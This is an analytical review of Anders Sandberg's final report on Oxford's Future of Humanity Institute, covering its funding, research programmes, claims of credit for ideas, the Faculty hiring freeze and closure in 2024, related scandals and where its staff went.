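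Sandberg also describes Open Philanthropy's money as unrestricted. That fits the 2017 grant, £1m of which went into FHI's reserves, but the 2018 award was for work on AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy. Its largest parts were for a training programme, biosecurity researchers and the governance group. He mentions only these two "major" grants. Open Philanthropy lists six others totalling about $6.2m, including two for research scholars and one for doctoral students. Its awards to FHI total about $20.4m, several times what the institute had raised in its first decade.

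### The peak, and 2020

FHI had about 24 people, including associates, at the end of 2016. Just before the pandemic it had grown to about 40 staff, not counting interns, summer fellows and visitors. Sandberg reprints a floor plan from October 2019, when the offices were at their fullest, and recalls research meetings with standing room only. Staff could set up their own groups and run them with little interference.

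Much of the growth came from people early in their careers. FHI had plenty of applicants, but often found them too attached to their own narrow topics and not interested enough in other people's. The two-year Research Scholars Programme, which Cotton-Barratt led, was meant to fix this. In 2018 FHI also began funding doctoral students at Oxford, in subjects from law to zoology. The 2018 award included money for up to eight of them.

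It is hard to tell from the report whether the larger institute was proportionally more productive. Open Philanthropy had worried in *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) that it wouldn't be. The foundation thought that a substantial fraction of FHI's most important work came from Bostrom, whose research already had funding and who gave junior staff relatively little guidance. Sandberg gives a publication count for 2005 to 2007 but not for these years.

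Sandberg's account of FHI's final years begins in early 2020. The biosecurity team noticed the coronavirus outbreak early and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. On 6 March, two weeks before the lockdown, FHI celebrated the release of Ord's *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers. FHI researchers then set up a forecasting project that advised officials from several governments and, according to Sandberg, reached 10,000 users a day.

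In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Jan Brauner and colleagues estimated how well government measures worked against COVID-19. Sandberg calls it one of the ten "most widely referenced" papers in the journal's history. That can't be true of academic citations, because other papers in *Science* have tens of thousands. He may have been thinking of mentions in the news and on social media.

FHI also started a programme on digital minds under the philosopher Robert Long. Its central question was whether AI systems could have interests that people ought to respect. Carl Shulman and Bostrom had raised the possibility of "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would gain far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. Long and others later assessed current AI systems against existing scientific theories of consciousness. By then FHI was shrinking, because the Faculty had begun to freeze its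 hiring and fundraising in 2020.

### Handing a topic on

According to Sandberg, FHI repeatedly took up a neglected topic, grew it in what he calls a greenhouse, showed that progress was possible, attracted good people, and let the topic go once others had established it.

FHI followed whole brain emulation for sixteen years. An emulation would start from a very detailed scan of a brain's cells and connections. FHI held a workshop on the idea on 26 and 27 May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom then used the workshop to produce the 2008 roadmap, and the roadmap gave researchers from different fields a common description of the problem.

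FHI then continued working on the subject with few resources. Sandberg wrote about whether emulation was feasible and about its ethics, including how people should treat emulations, and he and Peter Eckersley asked whether emulation would be dangerous. Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI associate, worked out what an economy of emulated workers might look like in *The Age of Em* (2016). Neuroscientists, microscope builders and people mapping the connections between brain cells did the laboratory work elsewhere.

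In 2023 FHI and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, held another workshop in Oxford, with many of the original participants. Sandberg writes that many of the "blue-sky visions of 2007 are now practical reality". He must mean the tools for scanning and mapping, since nobody had emulated a human brain. The topic outlived FHI, and the Foresight Institute's *November 2024 Newsletter* (2024), published seven months after the closure, describes the organisation's own fellowships, prizes and grants for brain emulation.

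So FHI handed this topic on, though Sandberg himself describes the field as still small, and brain mapping would surely have advanced without a roadmap from philosophers. FHI handed on its study of automation in a similar way. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne developed a way to estimate which jobs machines could take over, which led to the famous figure of 47 per cent of jobs at risk, and their work continued in a separate Oxford programme. The greenhouse is partly a pattern that Sandberg saw in hindsight, and other cases fit it less well. FHI stopped working on enhancement largely because it had lost interest, and GovAI left in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions.

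### Who gets the credit

Sandberg makes his boldest claim in a short chapter on concepts, where he says that many now-common ideas were "originally invented at FHI" and names twelve. At least four of them originated earlier or elsewhere, mostly by his own evidence. Bostrom published his first paper on existential risks in 2002, and Sandberg's footnote traces differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones) to the same paper. "Astronomical Waste" dates from 2003, and elsewhere in the report Sandberg calls it "pre-FHI". Exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out what future machines could do, was Drexler's method long before he joined FHI in 2011. FHI's claim to whole brain emulation is also doubtful, since people had discussed uploading minds for years before the workshop.

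The slip is easy to understand, because "Astronomical Waste" mattered so much to FHI. The paper argues that reducing the risk of extinction should come before spreading into space quickly. Bostrom began from the view that more happy lives are better, and that the resources of space could support an enormous number of them. Every year of delay wastes some of those resources, but they will last for billions of years. If they last one billion, a delay of ten million years loses about one per cent of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth about as much as arriving ten million years sooner. Bostrom made this argument before he founded FHI, which spent much of the next two decades working out what followed from it.

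The claim is much stronger for the "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom and Sandberg described with Thomas Douglas. Suppose ten laboratories could each publish a dangerous discovery, and publishing would be a mistake. If each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging this, independently of the others, the chance that at least one publishes is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

The chance grows with the number of laboratories, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people in this position give weight to the group's judgment or, preferably, set up institutions to decide together. The idea of information hazards, true information that can cause harm, can also plausibly be credited to FHI, as Bostrom's paper on them came out in 2011.

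The Oxford Martin School had made looser claims in its 2018 announcement, which credited FHI's researchers with originating or pioneering nanotechnology, prediction markets and the "great filter", Hanson's idea that some step between dead matter and a spacefaring civilisation must be very unlikely. Those ideas belong to Drexler's and Hanson's individual careers. Sandberg is more careful in the final report, crediting the great filter to Hanson and calling him an associate.

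The subtitle of Ough's article calls FHI the centre "that brought us the concept of existential risk", although his text says Bostrom was already studying such risks in 2001. He says more cautiously that FHI's staff were "at least partially responsible" for a list of other ideas, which he takes from Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar. Moorhouse's *Discovering existential risk* (2021) traces thinking about humanity's fragility from the classical world through the Enlightenment. FHI added sustained, organised study. In the body of the final report, Sandberg likewise grants that people had considered extinction before and that outsiders often did "the lion's share of field building".

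Influence over wealthy people is harder to establish. *Ideas into Action*, the Oxford Martin School's review of its first ten years, called FHI's research "the impetus" for Musk's $10m programme on AI safety. Musk gave a different reason when he pledged the money, months before the Future of Life Institute chose the grant winners. He said that leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important. He had also praised *Superintelligence* in public, as Ough notes, so the book probably helped.

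### Fifteen years of mission statements

In an appendix, Sandberg collects the goals that FHI published on its website. In October 2005 FHI hoped to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects", and planned to study how technology might change human beings. By 2008 FHI had dropped the mentions of human beings and technology, and wanted only to bring "excellent scholarship" to big-picture questions, a version Sandberg finds bland. In 2011 it called itself the leading centre for such questions, which he finds boastful.

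The largest change came in 2016, when FHI promised to work where it could do the most good, on questions that were critically important, that others had neglected, and that it had some idea how to answer. This is close to the test effective altruists use to choose causes, and Sandberg says the movement had influenced how FHI picked its topics. From 2017 the aim was to explore "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future". The 2020 version kept that aim and added that FHI was "unique" and "world-leading".

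Sandberg concludes that the goals stayed fairly clear throughout, which is true only because they were so general. None of the versions he quotes mentions AI or existential risk, so FHI could drop enhancement and focus on those subjects instead without giving up anything it had promised.

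## How the final report explains the closure, and the lessons it draws

Sandberg gives the closure two paragraphs and a quotation from Bostrom. He blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", saying that FHI liked to move fast while the Faculty had rigid rules and made decisions slowly. He doesn't discuss FHI's own failures until a chapter of lessons some forty pages later, so anyone who reads only the history will think the Faculty alone caused the closure.

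### From slow grants to closure

Sandberg illustrates the problem with a joke unit of measurement. One "Oxford" is the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took FHI to get a small grant into its Faculty account after both the funder and the University had approved it. In a comment on an Effective Altruism Forum post about the report, Carrick Flynn confirmed the number and said he had dealt with the emails himself. Flynn was new to FHI's staff in 2016, so the episode may well date from the years of growth, although Sandberg includes it in his account of the final years. The number doesn't show who was at fault for so much correspondence.

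In 2020 the Faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his book about people who work on catastrophic risks, Ough (2025) writes that the freeze came late in the year and shocked FHI, though the Faculty sometimes relaxed it after negotiation. The ban on hiring probably did more damage than the ban on fundraising, because FHI still had much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant. Sandberg says FHI couldn't spend the money because the Faculty at first lacked the administrative capacity to hire people and then forbade hiring.

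FHI depended on hiring because most people came on contracts of two or three years, and it offered an extension to only about 30 per cent of them. If all 40 staff at the peak had been on first contracts of two and a half years, sixteen contracts would have ended each year. FHI would have extended about five and needed eleven new people a year to stay the same size. The real number was smaller, since several senior researchers stayed for more than a decade. But in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a post on his website, Sandberg admits that the turnover "really bit us once we could not hire".

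GovAI, by then FHI's largest team, left the University in 2021. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned that August. When Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts, left in June 2022, FHI was back to its 2017 size. The Faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. That year FHI also became unable to update its website. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, told Ough that he heard about the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker who wanted his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

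The delays had at least one harmful effect outside Oxford. Jan Kulveit had led FHI's COVID-19 forecasting project in the first wave, and wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered a grant that would have paid for outside software engineers, among other things. But the University found the grant too difficult to accept, so Kulveit had to give up the plan.

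### FHI's own part

In the chapter on lessons, Sandberg admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the Faculty. He says it made "serious missteps" in its messages to other parts of the University because it misjudged how people would take them. He advises others to find friendly insiders who can act as translators. He also thinks FHI kept its informal early structure for too long. He says a growing organisation has to replace that structure without becoming rigid, and writes that "in my opinion we somewhat failed" to do this.

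He gives no examples, but Ough's interviews supply some. The University rebuked staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty kept paying the monthly bill. These lapses were trivial, though they must have been tiresome for the people who dealt with them. FHI made a much more serious mistake when it asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this went down badly, understandably, since FHI was using a donor to bypass the Faculty.

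Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter is the best evidence of how FHI was managed, because he wrote it to Bostrom in 2021, when he still hoped FHI would improve. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated little with staff, and put his own research ahead of relations with the University. Someone passed the letter to the Faculty without Cotton-Barratt's involvement. Bostrom told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

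Former staff disagree about how much of the blame belongs to Bostrom. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote under the forum post that "garden variety incompetence" by Bostrom in handling the Faculty was probably the biggest single cause. Flynn wrote there that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". The two men worked at FHI in different years, Ó hÉigeartaigh from 2011 to 2015. He says he partly repaired the relationship with the Faculty, at least for a time. When he arrived, his colleagues regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly, and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the right process.

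This is good evidence that early conflicts were avoidable, but weaker evidence about 2020, when FHI was far larger and both sides had years of grievances. Several former staff told Ough that relations had worsened in 2018, when Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty. Timpson declined to comment, so only the former staff's account is public.

Some FHI staff foresaw the danger. A former member told Ough that in a 2019 brainstorming exercise, staff listed things that could destroy the institute and voted on them. Many of them suggested some form of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

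### Oxford's explanation

A University spokesperson told The Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The spokesperson praised FHI's contribution and said researchers elsewhere in the University would probably continue the work. The student newspaper Cherwell published another version of the statement in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, in which the University called the decision "difficult" and thanked the research team. Neither version gives a reason for the closure. When Ough sent the University detailed questions, it replied with the statement about structures.

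Bostrom told Ough that the University had given him a more specific reason, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him. Lack of capacity could explain a freeze in 2020, when FHI was at its largest and had a record grant to spend on new staff. It is a less convincing explanation by the middle of 2022, when GovAI had gone and FHI had shrunk but the freeze continued. If the Faculty simply had too much work, it should also have been glad to see FHI leave. Senior staff discussed moving to the Faculty of Physics, joining a college, or leaving the University, but did none of these. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford name and suspected the Faculty of sabotaging the move to Physics, though Ough reports no evidence for that.

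A difference in values probably mattered as well. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom complained in April 2024 of a "pressure to conform" within a philosophy department when most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers. Sandberg's gentler account in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* compares Oxford to a coral reef, full of holes where odd fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that outgrew its hole and upset the neighbours when it tried to enlarge it. This fits the dates well, since the Faculty put up with FHI for fifteen years and imposed the freeze only after FHI's fastest growth.

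Oxford doesn't seem to have objected to FHI's subject matter. Within four months of the closure, it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, for big-picture thinking about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes the University designed the lab to replace FHI, with new staff and more deference to classical philosophy. That is a guess, but it would be strange for the Faculty to take on such a lab if it wanted nothing to do with the future of AI.

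The Faculty has never publicly explained why it imposed the freeze, what FHI would have had to do to end it, why it decided against renewing the contracts, or what happened to the unspent money. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Faculty was protecting its overworked administrators or wanted FHI gone.

### The two scandals

Sandberg mentions neither of the scandals that affected FHI in its last two years. Cherwell reported both alongside the closure but did not claim that they caused it.

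| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The Faculty freezes hiring and fundraising |
| 2021 | GovAI leaves; Cotton-Barratt resigns |
| November 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX goes bankrupt |
| January 2023 | Bostrom publishes his old email and an apology |
| August 2023 | The University clears Bostrom |
| Late 2023 | The Faculty decides not to renew contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

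Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was a prominent backer of effective altruism and planned to give large sums to projects focused on the long-term future. Ough writes that FHI staff were among those travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was based, in the summer of 2022. The exchange collapsed in November (Ough says October), and its customers found that he had defrauded them. The collapse can't have caused the freeze, which began two years earlier. It may have hurt FHI's reputation in Oxford, but nobody has produced evidence that it affected the Faculty's decision.

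The email is a more plausible influence. In 1996 Bostrom, then 23, wrote to a mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur when describing how readers would take the remark. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of FHI's outlook, found the message. When Bostrom heard that Torres was about to publish it, he released it himself with an apology, calling it "disgusting". He added that he was no expert on whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology. The University suspended him while it investigated, and in August 2023 it told him it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

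The Faculty decided on the contracts only months later, so the affair could have contributed to the decision. Bostrom asked the University whether it had, and the University said no. That denial is weak evidence, because an employer that had just cleared someone would have good reason not to admit closing his institute over the same matter. A comment under *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a short forum post, is more useful. The commenter had taken part in a review of FHI's place in Oxford before the controversy, and described relations with the Faculty and University as already "highly dysfunctional". If that account is right, the University was weighing FHI's future before anyone there had heard of the email.

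The affair probably harmed FHI most by removing its director when it needed one. During the suspension, Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. Staff asked the University what would happen to them, and according to Ough it refused to speak to them because this was a matter for the director. Sandberg had posted the apology on Twitter on Bostrom's behalf, so he knew the story well. His report is poorer for leaving the affair out, even if the freeze had already done most of the damage.

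### Advice for another FHI

Sandberg advises funders that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. FHI's early years support this, because its researchers had to write about enhancement to pay the bills. Part of the 2018 grant went unspent, which suggests that funders should also ask who will control the account and the contracts, though Sandberg doesn't draw this lesson.

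Anders Sandberg recommends working on topics before they become fashionable. AI safety is the obvious success, but a list of successes can't show how often this approach works. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, he admits that FHI's researchers often found their methods inadequate for a hard problem, noted where they had got stuck so that others could try, and moved on.

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was poor and perhaps even harmful. She objects to treating existential risks such as AI and pandemics as separate categories, because she thinks particular institutions and incentives raise the overall level of danger. Ough gives the example of factory farming, which makes new diseases more likely, yet people who study existential risk tend to work on remedies such as better protective equipment. FHI usually answered that looking for deeper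 causes was reasonable but unlikely to bring a small institute quick results. Sandberg concedes to critics like Cremer that FHI's shared picture of the world may have needed more constant challenge.

He advises hiring from a mix of disciplines and avoiding rigid rules about credentials. FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from fields outside philosophy. He says the University also kept FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups by insisting on conventional academic careers. He gives no cases or numbers, so this claim is hard to check.

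Sandberg also wants operations staff who understand what the institute is for. The best at FHI joined the discussions and helped write papers. Flynn had a law degree from Yale and started by volunteering for basic office tasks. Singh worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. Flynn confirms this and says that such devotion had terrible effects on people's health and families. He is grateful for these sacrifices but doesn't want anyone to repeat them. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that FHI praised people for overworking when it should have fixed the causes. Sandberg reprints Bostrom's tribute to these "heroic efforts" but doesn't include overwork in his list of failures.

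His defence of short contracts is the most disputed part of the advice. He argues that FHI could take a chance on unusual people only if their jobs would soon end, because the University made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. He also thinks the contracts selected for people who loved the work over "careerists". The philosopher Richard Chappell replied on the forum that short contracts also exclude mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would have to give up a permanent post. That seems right, and the contracts would have made senior people from other disciplines even harder to attract.

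Short contracts are also hard to reconcile with Sandberg's call for enough stability to do long-term research. In practice FHI had both, because a few senior people stayed for many years while a larger group came and went. The senior people had time to develop an idea over a decade, but the junior ones carried most of the risk. An institute outside a university could dismiss people in the ordinary way, so it would have much less need for this arrangement.

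His advice to protect researchers from bureaucracy without ignoring university politics presents a similar difficulty. While Bostrom kept his time free for thinking, someone else had to deal with the Faculty, and Ough's sources agree that he spent little time on it himself. Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings suggest that one trusted person with enough authority could have done it for him. FHI's senior staff later discussed bringing in a chief executive and leaving Bostrom in charge of research, but this never happened.

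An anonymous member whom Sandberg quotes doubts that anyone could copy FHI from a description of its structure. In this member's view, FHI succeeded because of rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and an administrator who reproduced the structure without them would be running a "cargo cult". If that's true, the report's account of what went wrong is more useful than its account of what worked, because any research group can neglect its host institution or outgrow its management.

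### The successors

GovAI left the University but kept working on AI governance, which makes it the closest thing to an experiment on FHI's structure. It was still operating in 2025, and Sandberg considers it a great success. But governments and companies had become very interested in AI governance by then, so GovAI might have prospered anywhere that let it hire.

The Global Priorities Institute stayed in the Faculty and remained open after FHI closed. In his mid-2025 book, Ough still described it as having survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, and he thought it less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. So the Faculty's rules were not enough to close an institute with similar concerns, at least one that produced the kind of work philosophers recognise.

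Most of FHI's best-known people have chosen to work outside universities. By April 2024 Bostrom was principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. It was registered as a company in August 2023, before the Faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts, so he may already have been preparing to leave. He told Ough he had had his "fill of academia". Sandberg planned to keep living in Oxford but joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, which is part of an institute outside any university. He hoped the center would become something like FHI for northern Europe.

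By 2025, Ord and Moorhouse were working at Forethought, an Oxford non-profit with no tie to the University. MacAskill also works there. Ough's magazine article places Ord at the Oxford Martin School instead, and he may have held both posts. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. People who had spent years at FHI apparently came to value the freedom to hire and spend more than the Oxford name that had once made them reluctant to leave.
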